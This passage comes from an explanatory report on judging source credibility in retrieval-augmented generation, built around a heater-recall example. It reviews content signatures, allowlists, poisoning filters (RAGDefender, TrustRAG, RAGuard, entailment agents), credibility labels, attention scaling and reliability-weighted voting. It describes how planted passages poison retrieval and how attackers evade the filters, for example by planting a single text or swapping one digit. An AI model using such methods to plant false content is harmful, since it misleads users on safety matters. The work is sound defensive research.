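Both lists and priors depend on identifying who published a page. The system usually infers this from the web address, which fails when the content moves to another site. If a retailer reposts the recall notice on its own site, a domain filter treats it as the retailer's page and may drop it. A digital signature can identify a document's signer wherever the document is posted.

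To sign a document, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the entire contents. Changing a single letter produces a different hash. The software then signs the hash with a private key, a secret that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. A certificate links the public key to a name, and the person checking has to trust whoever issued the certificate.

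C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard built on this method. Its content credentials are signed records attached to a file that can state when and where it was created, how it was edited and whether AI was used. Software that supports the standard recomputes the hash, checks the signature and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The signing key often belongs to the camera or the editing program, and the core standard doesn't directly cover the identity of people or organizations. A filter meant to confirm that the regulator itself issued the notice might therefore need one of the extensions that add identity.

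The record may also have gaps. Software can change a file without updating its credential, and C2PA (2025) says that people can still trust such a file based on who signs it next. They are then relying more on the later signer's reputation than on a complete history.

For the heater, these checks would catch someone who altered one character of the model number in a signed notice, but not the seller who signs a page claiming that there is no recall. That signature would be valid because the seller wrote the page and nobody has changed it. A blogger can also sign an honest mistake, and a page signed in March remains validly signed after an October recall makes it wrong. C2PA states that provenance alone can't show whether content is true or accurate. Signatures protect a good publisher's documents from tampering, but someone still has to determine which publishers are good.

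The system can learn even less from a missing credential. Credentials are optional, and people can strip them from a file, although an invisible watermark may let software find the record again. C2PA's answer on whether to distrust media without credentials is "maybe", and it says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which unsigned material always counts for less. If the regulator hasn't adopted the standard, a filter that requires credentials would throw out the recall notice and could keep the seller's signed denial.

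Content credentials are best known for their use in photos and video, but answering systems mostly read text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a software package, describes ways to attach credentials to text under version 2.4 of the standard, including one that uses invisible characters. However, RAG systems split documents into chunks, and a hash of a whole document won't match a 100-word chunk of it. The system would have to verify the credential during indexing, before it splits the page, and store the result with every chunk.

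### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

The claim that someone can be held responsible for a filter is strongest when an organization writes and publishes its own list, as a company using OpenAI's or Anthropic's domain filters could. By contrast, OpenAI describes the sources behind its healthcare search by type, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, without naming each one, so a doctor can't tell from the description whether a particular journal is included. Commercial interests can also shape a list. Wolters Kluwer sells the articles that its AI consults, and a service that relies on licensing deals could lack a good journal because the two sides couldn't agree on a price. People also disagree about who should rate sources.

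Another difficulty is that a website can have many authors. A newspaper may host readers' comments, a university may host students' pages, and a regulator may run a public database of unverified complaints. One of the five sites in OpenAI's sample allowlist, ClinicalTrials.gov, publishes records that the companies and researchers running the trials submit themselves. When an allowlist entry automatically covers every subdomain, the operator may approve a forum without knowing that it exists. Anything an attacker plants on a listed site would also pass the filter.

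More precise entries help somewhat. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that an entry naming a subdomain covers only that subdomain, and that a search entry can also name a section of a site, such as example.com/blog. Section entries don't work for Claude's separate tool for opening a page at a known address, which compares only domains. A developer who blocked example.com/forum would keep the forum out of the search results, but Claude could still open one of its threads from a link. If the developer allowed only example.com/recalls, the search could find a recall notice there, but the page-opening tool wouldn't load it.

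The most serious objection is wrongful exclusion, which happens when a filter removes a true page that would have improved the answer. Suppose that several people on an owners' forum report that the heater's thermostat has started to smoke, and two of them post photographs, but the regulator hasn't investigated and the manufacturer has said nothing. An allowlist of official sites removes the only warning. The model may then tell the user, accurately, that it found no recall, and she will probably take that to mean that the heater is safe.

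Reranking can lose the warning too. Suppose the forum thread has a similarity of 0.95 to her question. Multiplied by the prior of 0.40 that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give to user-generated content, that yields a score of 0.38. A government page of general advice on heaters, with a similarity of 0.50 and a prior of 0.90, scores 0.45. Three such pages would fill the top three places with advice such as keeping the heater away from curtains.

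Most alarming forum threads don't point to a real danger, so a filter shouldn't always let forums through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 heater models with no recall notice have a dangerous fault, and owners of six of those models report it online. Owners also post similar complaints about 20 of the 980 sound models, perhaps because they left dust on the heating element. Only six of the 26 models with complaints, or 23%, are dangerous. A filter that removes forums spares users 20 false alarms but also hides six real warnings. Most people would gladly accept that many false alarms about a heater that might catch fire. If the complaints were about a rattling noise, they might prefer the filter.

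An operator can reduce the damage and still keep the list. The system can tell the user that it searched only official sites, so that she doesn't take an empty result as reassurance. It can also run a second, wider search when the first finds nothing, and label the results as unconfirmed. A finer rule would admit weak sources only when they warn of a problem, which would let in the forum thread and still exclude the three blogs. But that rule depends on each page's content, so a list of domains can't apply it.

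## Filters that check what a document says

An allowlist can let through a false denial posted on the regulator's own forum and block an accurate warning from a new consumer group. A filter that checks what a page says could get both cases right by detecting that the forum post contradicts the official notice and that the consumer group's page gives the same model number and date as the notice. Such a filter could still remove bad pages before the model reads them, and nobody would have to rate every publisher in advance.

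Most published filters don't check facts this directly. Researchers designed them to stop knowledge poisoning, and many look for signs that an attacker wrote a passage, such as repetition or unnatural wording. These signs are easy to detect, but a filter that relies on them can reject honest pages and miss false ones.

### Passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants several passages for one question will often produce near-copies, because each has to match the question and support the same wrong answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduces RAGDefender, a filter that relies on this similarity. In MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and passages, planted passages had an average similarity to one another of 0.976 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.309 for genuine passages.

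RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, then picks out that many. If a single passage could answer the question, it divides the passages into two clusters by how close their embeddings are. It then finds the five words that stand out most in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it treats the larger cluster as the planted one. Otherwise, it treats the smaller cluster as planted.

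If the estimate is n, RAGDefender lists the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, the number of pairs that n passages can form, and removes the n passages that feature most heavily in that list. When an answer needs several passages, the genuine evidence is often too varied for clustering to work well, so RAGDefender instead counts a passage toward the estimate if its mean and median similarity to the others are both above the typical values for the set.

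In the heater example, the three blogs would probably form one cluster and the regulator's notice the other. RAGDefender would estimate that there are three planted documents, identify A–B, A–C and B–C as the closest pairs, and remove all three blogs. But if three newspapers reprinted the regulator's press release and one blogger denied the recall, the same steps would remove the newspapers and keep the blog. RAGDefender detects repetition, which is a sign of planting only where honest publishers rarely repeat one another.

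The clustering rule also removes at least one passage every time, even when nobody has planted any, because each cluster has at least one member. In Kim and colleagues' tests without an attack, accuracy fell by only 2% with Gemini and didn't measurably change with the other models, possibly because four of the five genuine passages for each question were irrelevant to the answer.

RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, when 20 planted passages were mixed with five genuine ones. It detected an average of 18.8 of the 20 planted passages (94%) but estimated that there were 21.4, so if both averages describe the same runs, it also removed two or three of the five genuine passages. With equal numbers of planted and genuine passages, it wrongly grouped genuine ones with planted ones 0.54% of the time. Filtering took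 about 0.77 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

Rewording the planted passages helped the attacker only slightly. The attack succeeded 8% of the time with paraphrased passages, 12% with synonyms, and 15% when the researchers made the passages as different from one another as they could. RAGDefender did much worse in one of the other RAG systems they tested, where it lowered the attack's success rate on MS MARCO only from 87% to 78%.

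*TrustRAG* (2025) and *SeCon-RAG* (2025) start from the same assumption. SeCon-RAG looks for tight clusters before the system selects its passages. TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and treats an unusually dense one as suspicious. The language model then writes down what it learned in training about the question, and the system removes remaining passages that conflict with this or are irrelevant. This second stage could catch a lone false page, which has no near-copies for clustering to detect. But it requires a model that learned roughly the right answer in training. A model that finished training before October would have no information about an October recall, and might favor the bloggers' version.

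Filters that look for unusual passages have the opposite weakness. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for odd patterns in retrieval scores. With one planted passage in the results, it intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five, it intercepted none, because the planted passages had become the norm. They also found that filters, including TrustRAG, can cause wrong answers as well as prevent them.

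### Odd wording and excessive relevance

RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe, examines each passage separately. (It is unrelated to a benchmark of the same name.) It retrieves three times as many passages as the model will receive, so that it can remove some and still have enough, and then tests how natural each one reads. For a passage R it computes

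f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀ … rᵢ₋₁)

where |R| is the number of words and p is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2, gives each word after the words before it. Stilted or garbled text gets a high value. RAGuard computes f separately for the two halves of the passage and rejects the passage if the values differ by an extreme amount or if the higher one is extreme. It also rejects passages that are extremely similar to the question, as planted texts tend to be.

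A value is "extreme" if it falls in the outer 2.5% for a random sample of 1,000 passages from the collection. The difference between halves can be extreme in either direction, so the tests could together reject up to 10% of sound passages. Taken literally, the similarity test would reject far more, because almost anything a search returns is closer to the question than a random passage. A developer would have to set that test's threshold using genuine search results. Even then, a regulator's help page with the user's exact question as its heading might fail.

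Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on five datasets, two of them rewritten versions of others, with 100 questions each and five planted texts per question. Against PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, RAGuard missed 3% to 8% of the planted texts and wrongly rejected 2% to 10% of sound ones. It missed 4% to 8% of the planted texts when GPT-4 reworded them, and 1% to 2% when people rewrote them by hand, fewer than of the originals. This suggests that the human rewriters didn't remove the signs that RAGuard detects, which is strange if the rewriting was meant to hide them.

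A later study supports this suspicion. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the standard PoisonedRAG code leaves a giveaway in every planted passage, and that a filter can score well by detecting little else. They rebuilt RAGuard and ran it and two other filters on Natural Questions, with and without the giveaway:

| Filter | Planted passages missed | Sound passages removed | Missed without the giveaway | Sound removed without the giveaway | Seconds per question |
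| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGuard | 19% | 7% | 76% | 6% | 0.49 |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 3% | 17% | 12% | 0.02 |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 0% | 15% | 7% | 15% | 0.13 |

The search still returned 93% of the planted passages when they lacked the giveaway, so omitting it did little to reduce retrieval. RAGDefender and TrustRAG were less affected because the planted passages still resembled one another. They would lose that advantage too if an attacker planted only one text.

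These tests are small, with 40 questions per collection, and a rebuilt filter may not match the original exactly. Kumar and Sahaym had to correct a mistake in their own rebuild of a different defense. But the gap between 19% and 76% is too large to be noise, and it makes similar results on the same planted texts hard to trust.

False alarms depend even more on the data. TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 1% of sound passages from a medical collection and 67% from a financial one. When Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG, it removed 52% to 74% of sound passages during attacks and 21% to 47% when there was no attack. They were comparing it with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. A developer would still need to measure the false alarm rate on the documents their own system will search.

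### Testing whether the evidence supports a claim

Entailment tests come closer to checking facts. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the recall notice and the sentence "there is no recall on this heater", it should report a contradiction.

A contradiction between passages doesn't show which one is wrong. One filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt keeps a large group of passages that don't contradict one another. Across their four collections, it missed 79% to 100% of the planted passages, removed about a fifth to a half of the sound ones, and took 7.3 seconds per question. Five planted passages that make the same false claim are consistent with one another, so a filter like this can easily keep them and remove the accurate ones.

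*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines entailment with other evidence in an "evaluation agent". Before the model answers, the agent checks each document for five warning signals: suspicious phrases such as orders to ignore other text, odd formatting, contradictions between the document's two halves, contradictions with other documents, and an embedding far from the rest. After the model answers, an entailment test measures how well the documents support the answer. Only the checks for the five signals can filter out documents before the model reads them, but a developer can use those checks alone.

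The results feed into a Trust Index:

T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is the support for the answer, C is the agreement among documents, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. The agent trusts the result if T is at least 0.5. If F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9, then T is 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59, so the agent would trust a set of documents that it rates as 90% likely to be poisoned. To prevent this, the researchers multiply T by a penalty once P exceeds 0.70. When P is 0.9, the penalty is 1 − 0.4 × (0.2/0.3), or 0.73, which lowers T to 0.43 and triggers a warning.

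The main test used 100 samples, 15 of them poisoned, with questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The agent caught six of the 15 and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 91%. Trusting every sample would have scored 85%. In a separate run it caught every planted instruction, but those are prompt injections rather than false claims. It caught 53% of documents with an added contradiction, 20% of those with subtly misleading qualifiers, and none of those in which the researchers had only swapped a name or number. The percentages are rough because each run had only 15 poisoned samples.

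Giri and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but the swaps they did test are harder to catch. If someone copies the recall notice and changes one digit of the model number, the copy reads naturally, contains no orders and resembles a genuine notice. The researchers conclude that catching such edits takes outside knowledge. In a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, the agent caught 58% of swaps because some altered identifiers conflicted with other documents, but most of its warnings there were false alarms.

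Entailment alone caught none of the 15, because the test checks whether the documents support the answer, and a false document supports an answer that repeats it. On a second dataset, FEVER, the whole agent scored 73%, worse than trusting everything. The agent also added 14.7 seconds per question, though the researchers expect faster hardware to bring that below two seconds.

### What false alarms cost

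Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations, 12 of which gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the filter would use in practice. This is a serious omission because most passages in an ordinary collection are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate means that many of them are wrongly flagged.

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 passages are false, and that a filter catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

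| | Removed | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False passages | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound passages | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 27% of the removed passages were false. To remove more false passages than sound ones, the filter would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.8%. This problem is hard to see in the poisoning tests because planted passages often make up half or more of the results. If half of the 10,000 passages were false, the same filter would remove 4,500 false ones and 250 sound ones, so 95% of its removals would be correct.

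The filter may still be worth using. It reduces the false share of the collection from 2% to 0.2%, and most of the 490 lost passages probably repeat information found in other passages. Cheng and colleagues argue that the sound text RAGuard removes is mostly irrelevant or of low quality. That argument works for a question with dozens of good sources, but there may be only one recall notice for the heater. A filter that deletes one sound page in 20 has a 5% chance of deleting that notice if its errors are random.

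A filter's errors may well be concentrated in certain kinds of document. Recall notices, for example, are full of model numbers and legal phrases, which a language model may rate as improbable text. A filter that misjudges one notice for this reason will probably misjudge others. An operator could check for this by running the filter on a few hundred real notices before using it.

### Whether a verifier only moves the judgment

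One objection to a verifier built on a language model is that a model is still judging the documents, only at an earlier stage. If the answering model can't detect that a seller paid for a denial, another model trained on much the same text may not be able to either. This objection applies especially to TrustRAG's second stage, which relies on what a language model learned in training. It mostly doesn't apply to RAGDefender, which counts words and compares embeddings, but RAGDefender doesn't assess whether a document's claims are true.

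The objection matters more if the two models tend to fail on the same pages. Suppose the verifier lets through 10% of false pages, and the answering model would accept 30% of all false pages if it read them. If the failures are independent, 3% of false pages affect answers. If the answering model would accept every false page that the verifier lets through, the figure is 10%. That is a third of what it would be without the verifier, but more than three times the estimate a developer would get by multiplying the two rates.

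The verifier's task is also easier. The answering model must find the relevant facts, reconcile them and write a reply, while an entailment model only chooses among three labels for a pair of texts. It can choose the wrong label, but a planted instruction can't make it write something else, and developers can test it on thousands of labeled pairs. Yu and colleagues' system also divides the work into narrow tasks.

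A verifier with a narrow task can still fail in unexpected ways. The entailment model that Giri and colleagues used gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts, so they stopped using contradiction against the answer as a warning sign. The Trust Index also depended on which model wrote the answers. With Qwen 3.5, which tends to produce hedged answers, the agent wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean samples because phrases like "based on the provided context" lowered the support score. The best threshold was 0.71 for Llama 3.3, 0.58 for Mistral 7B and 0.43 for Qwen, so a verifier that worked well with one answering model could fail with another.

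The researchers could find these faults because the agent records its scores. Using the stored values for support, agreement and poisoning, they tested 125 other combinations of weights without generating new answers, and none did better than the original. If an answering model instead discounts some documents as it reads them, without recording scores, researchers have no such values to reanalyze.

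The strongest part of the reply is that a filter can check a document against separate evidence, but most of these filters don't. They compare the retrieved passages with one another, with the question or with the answer, so an attacker who controls the search results also controls much of what the filter relies on. A verifier that looked up the heater's model number in the regulator's recall database could catch the altered digit in the copied notice, whichever site it was on. It could also confirm the consumer group's warning. But someone would first have to decide to trust the regulator's database, which is a judgment about a source.

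## Scoring sources outside the model and weighing them inside it

A developer who trusts a regulator more than a shopping blog can remove the blog or keep it and give it less weight. Supporters of a middle position would keep the blog, but they wouldn't leave the weighting entirely to the model. They want the pipeline to score each source and the model to weigh all the sources in proportion to their scores when it answers.

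A pipeline can record how often a source has been right over hundreds of questions, which a model can't learn from four pages about one heater. Keeping the low-scored pages also makes scoring mistakes less harmful, because the consumer group's warning still reaches the model even if the system wrongly scores the group low.

The drawback is that bad pages also reach the model, so this arrangement works only if a low score reduces a page's influence. Researchers have tried writing the score beside the page, reducing the model's attention to the page, and taking a weighted vote among the sources.

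### Labels that a model learns to use

Pan and colleagues call their labeling method Credibility-aware Generation, or CAG. The pipeline puts each document at one of three levels, which we can number from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It starts with the document's relevance R, lowers it if the document is old, and caps the result at the reliability S of the source:

credibility = min(max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S)

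T is the time between publication and the question, and floor means rounding down. A language model sets the threshold, between one week and six months, by estimating how long news on the subject stays current. Suppose the threshold is three months, and blog B, which is seven months old, has a relevance of 3. Rounding 7/3 down gives 2, so the blog's relevance drops to level 1.

Because the formula takes the lower of two values, one weakness is enough for a low label. The similarity scores in the heater example run from 0.80 to 0.90. If the system divides that range into three equal parts, the regulator's notice falls in the lowest and gets level 1, even though it is recent and comes from the best source. The blogs also get level 1, because of who wrote them. A filter that discarded everything at level 1 would then leave the model with no sources.

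To train models to use the labels, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions, their known answers and the labeled documents. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that reached each answer by discussing both the documents' content and their labels, and the team trained small open models on these explanations. The training labels reflected only relevance, but the trained models also did well when the labels reflected dates and sources.

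The team then compared labeling with discarding. One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions, with fake articles that language models wrote to support a wrong option. The other used 321 questions whose answers change over time, with outdated and irrelevant pages mixed in. These are the results when 75% of the news was fake and 80% of the documents for the time-sensitive questions were unhelpful. A score of 1 means every response contained the right answer.

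| Model and treatment | Fake news | Time-sensitive questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, no help | 0.231 | 0.579 |
| GPT-3.5, documents reordered by relevance | 0.427 | 0.632 |
| GPT-3.5, labels | 0.408 | 0.673 |
| GPT-3.5, low-scored documents discarded | 0.291 | 0.769 |
| GPT-3.5, labels and an instruction to reason about them | 0.450 | 0.806 |
| CAG-7B, trained to use labels | 0.442 | 0.826 |

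Without the extra instruction, GPT-3.5 did better with labels than with discarding on fake news, but worse on time-sensitive questions. The same was true of the five untrained open models in the comparison.

The fake-news result is odd. Every fake article came from a source with low reliability, so discarding low-scored documents should have removed all the fakes and left the genuine article. A model given only the genuine article should score far higher than 0.291 on questions with four options, where guessing would score about 0.25. The filter probably often removed the genuine article as well, for the same reason it would remove the recall notice. If so, the result is a reason not to discard documents by a score that mixes relevance, date and source, but it isn't good evidence against discarding unreliable sources.

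CAG-7B did better on both tests than GPT-3.5 did with low-scored documents discarded, but Pan and colleagues never tested the trained model with those documents discarded. Its lead therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of keeping the documents. Training may not have been essential, since GPT-3.5 came close to CAG-7B on one test and slightly beat it on the other when told to reason about the labels. When only half the news was fake, GPT-3.5 with plain labels scored 0.604 and CAG-7B scored 0.473. The models date from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the missing test of a trained model with documents discarded would matter with any model.

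Pan and colleagues also tested perfect labels. They used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages, with 20 passages per question and up to 90% of them irrelevant. Labels computed from relevance gave CAG-7B a score of 0.340. When they instead labeled the passages that held the evidence as high and the rest as low, the score rose to 0.626. The larger CAG-13B improved from 0.408 to 0.656.

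This suggests that producing good scores is harder than getting a trained model to use them. But the perfect labels marked which passages contained the answer, rather than which sources were reliable. Perfect knowledge of every publisher's honesty might help much less, because it wouldn't show which of 20 honest passages answered the question. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, perfect labels raised CAG-7B's score only from 0.496 to 0.505.

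Finer scores didn't help much. When the team replaced the three levels with a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-3.5 did worse on three of four datasets. A developer who isn't sure whether a blog should score 0.5 or 0.6 may lose little by calling it "low".

### Turning down the attention

A label may not affect a model's answer, because it is only more text in the input. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the model's internal calculations. When a language model produces a word, hundreds of components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier words in its input, which determine how much each word contributes. Each head's weights add up to one. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's words by a version of the document's credibility score, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again.

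The multiplier for a document with score s is

(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With scores of 0.90 for the notice and 0.50 for the blogs, the notice gets 1 and each blog gets 0. The affected heads then give no attention to the blogs, which is close to discarding them.

The multiplier also depends on which other documents the search returns. If the search adds a fifth page with a score of 0.35, each blog's multiplier rises from 0 to 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. The blogs gain influence only because the search found a worse page. A developer could avoid this by measuring every score against a fixed scale.

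CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers took 100 questions, each with one false document among the genuine ones. They stopped one head at a time from attending to the false document and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. Changing every head worked less well. With perfect scores, Llama 3 8B answered 36.9% of questions correctly when they changed the selected heads and 22.4% when they changed all of them.

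In the main test, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false article that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 also scored the documents. The share of correct answers on Natural Questions, in percent, was:

| Treatment | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four genuine passages only | 27.6 | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| False article added, no defense | 10.5 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
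| Scores written in the input | 12.5 | 11.2 | 24.2 |
| Low-scored documents excluded | 21.6 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| CrAM | 23.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 |

Writing the scores in the input barely helped the two weaker models. Excluding low-scored documents recovered most of the lost accuracy, and CrAM scored only 1.4 to 4.5 points higher than exclusion across this dataset and TriviaQA. Most of the benefit therefore came from stopping the false article from influencing the answer, and comparatively little came from keeping low-scored documents.

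With perfect scores, exclusion would remove only the false article and give the results in the table's first row. CrAM with perfect scores did better than that for all three models. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that the false articles sometimes denied the right answer by name, for instance by stating that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model could pick up the right answer from the denial. On TriviaQA, however, CrAM with perfect scores did two to three points worse than the genuine passages alone for two models and about the same for the third.

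CrAM needs no retraining, but developers must be able to change the model's attention weights. They can do this with an open model they run themselves, but usually not with a model they use through another company's API.

### A vote in which some sources count for more

A system can also have the model answer the question from each source alone, then count the answers with software. In the heater example, "no recall" wins by three votes to one.

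A weighted vote can reverse that result. If there are two possible answers and the sources make their errors independently, the right weight for a source with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as in the earlier calculation. The notice, at 90% accuracy, has a weight of ln(9), or 2.20. Each blog, at 60%, has a weight of ln(1.5), or 0.41, so the three together total about 1.2 and the notice outweighs them. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. A source that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its denial of a recall would count slightly in favor of one.

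Hwang and colleagues built RA-RAG (reliability-aware RAG) around such a vote. It retrieves documents from each source separately and has the model answer from those documents alone. The model might still answer from what it learned in training, and that answer would be counted as the source's. In one test with irrelevant documents, the model gave the right answer 26% of the time. RA-RAG therefore uses a second model to check whether the documents support each answer, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". This check cut the rate to 4%. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the system adds up the weights in each group.

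Querying every source would take many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable sources and stops when four have returned an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut average model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Keeping the sources apart limits a persuasive blog to affecting its own vote. But it also prevents the model from detecting that blog A has the wrong model number or that blog C copied A, and the ability to detect such problems was among the best reasons for letting a model judge the sources. The system has to combine all its information about a source into one weight.

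The formula for the weight matters too. RA-RAG doesn't use log-odds. Its weight is

v = N × w − 1

where w is the source's estimated reliability and N is the number of sources, which stands for the largest number of different answers they could give. With four heater pages, the notice gets 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6 and each blog gets 1.4. The blogs together get 4.2 and win. If N is 2, because "recall" and "no recall" are the only possible answers, the notice gets 0.8, the blogs get 0.6 between them, and the notice wins. The larger N makes sense for questions with many possible wrong answers, where a source that is right 60% of the time is far better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, it could give the wrong result even if every reliability score were correct.

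### Where in the pipeline credibility information helps

In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, information about publishers helped most when the model read it while answering. When that information came from expert ratings, it did the most harm in the ranking, where adding credibility scores to relevance scores lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 2.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the model.

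Even at the answering stage, how the researchers asked the question often mattered more than the information about publishers. Telling Llama 3.1 to reason step by step, with no information about publishers, raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 77.6%. Adding expert descriptions raised it only to 78.1%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen-2's accuracy from 78.4% to 72.3%, and adding the descriptions didn't restore it.

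The publishers' descriptions also didn't make up for missing context. On the questions where people had confirmed the conflict, the team replaced whole paragraphs with single sentences but kept the descriptions. Llama 3.1's score fell from 72.8% to 62.4%, and Qwen-2's from 78.4% to 72.8%.

In the same study, an unweighted vote barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Each model answered from every paragraph separately and took the majority answer. Accuracy was just under 80%, about the same as for always answering "no". Macro-F1, which weights both answers equally, was only about 46%, against 44% for always answering "no".

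In another version, the model answered separately from each paragraph, shown with its publisher's description, then read all its answers and reasons and chose a final answer. Qwen-2 and Mistral scored 11 to 13 points lower this way than when they read all the described paragraphs together, though Llama 3.1 scored higher. RA-RAG avoids this second reading by combining the answers with a formula, but Ge and colleagues didn't test a vote weighted by reliability.

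These results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that excluding documents worked much better than writing scores in the input. The documents may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues' false articles were invented, so deleting them lost little useful information. Ge and colleagues deleted real web pages because of who had published them, and some of those pages probably contained useful evidence. Their models also received a description in words, which may be easier to use than a bare number. If the documents do explain the difference, developers should discard clearly fabricated pages and keep those that merely come from a doubtful publisher.

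All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may use labels better. Khatri and colleagues' 2026 comparison included newer models, but it doesn't settle this because its labels described the kind of conflict between sources, not which source to believe.

### Estimating reliability without a fact-checker

Each of these methods needs scores, and expert ratings cover only some publishers. RA-RAG estimates the rest by comparing sources with one another. The operator prepares a set of questions that the sources' documents can answer, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and every source starts with the same weight. The procedure then has two steps:

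1. The sources vote on every question, and the system treats the winning answers as correct.
2. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". The system converts these shares into new weights.

The method repeats the steps until the weights settle or it reaches a set limit, and nobody has to check the answers. A source that often agrees with the winning answers gains weight, so it counts for more in the next round.

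Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine simulated sources. Good sources gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and each source covered 60% of the questions. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. Accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, in percent, was:

| Bad sources among the nine | Ordinary RAG | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG |
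| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

With seven bad sources out of nine, RA-RAG did as well as a version that knew every source's true reliability. The design of the test made it possible to identify the two honest sources by looking for agreement. Whenever a bad source gave a false answer, it picked one of nine wrong answers independently of the other sources, so the false answers were spread across different options. On an average question, the seven bad sources would give about 3.8 false answers, or 0.42 for each wrong answer, while the right answer would get about 1.5 votes, some of them from bad sources that happened to be right.

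The researchers also tried real sources: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. Their system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from Google News results. It estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the second politician, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. For the X account, the system estimated 66.0%, while the researchers found 73.8% in their own checks.

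These estimates are fairly close, but they concern well-known people whose claims get a lot of coverage. Some of the news articles may have reported fact-checkers' verdicts, in which case the system was partly relying on human checking. It judged about 95% and 93% of the politicians' individual claims correctly but only 80% of the X account's, which the researchers attribute to a lack of other sources on recent events. They also expect difficulty with specialized topics, and a recall that the regulator announced this morning is both recent and specialized.

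Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, update each source's reliability score after each answer instead. Each source's owner keeps control of its documents. The system ranks documents by a mixture of relevance and the source's reliability score, and passes the top few to the model. It then measures how much each document influenced the answer, for example by leaving out sentences and seeing how much the answer changes. It adds that influence to the source's reliability score if the user reports that the answer was right, and subtracts it if the user reports that the answer was wrong. A separate score records whether the model used the source's documents.

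The system stores the scores on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can easily rewrite, so the owners can see when a score changed and which question caused the change. They can't tell from the record whether the user's feedback was true. Each source update costs roughly one to three cents.

In the team's tests, six simulated sources ranged from clean to completely corrupted. When all six covered the same material, the system raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 30.6% to 42.7%, close to the 44.2% achieved with clean documents. These figures exclude the first 500 questions, which the system used to learn the scores. When each source held only part of the material, the gain shrank to about two points, from 28.7% to 30.6%. The system had learned which source was most reliable and sometimes promoted that source's irrelevant documents. Real publishers resemble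 this second case, since a regulator with an excellent record on recalls may publish nothing about which heater is quietest.

### When sources agree for the wrong reasons

RA-RAG's estimates work when sources are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same false answer. Suppose, however, that the seller runs all three blogs, and that the operator estimates reliability from questions about ten of the seller's heaters, all under recall. The blogs deny all ten recalls and the regulator confirms them, so with equal starting weights the blogs win every vote three to one. The system then rates the blogs 100% reliable and the regulator 0%. Under RA-RAG's formula with four sources, each blog's weight rises to 3 and the regulator's falls to −1. Further rounds don't correct this, because the blogs now win by a wider margin.

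Honest sources can cause the same problem. Several newspapers may print one agency's mistaken story, or a dozen sites may still carry an answer that was correct last year but is now wrong. The log-odds formula doesn't protect against this either, since it counts each copy as new evidence.

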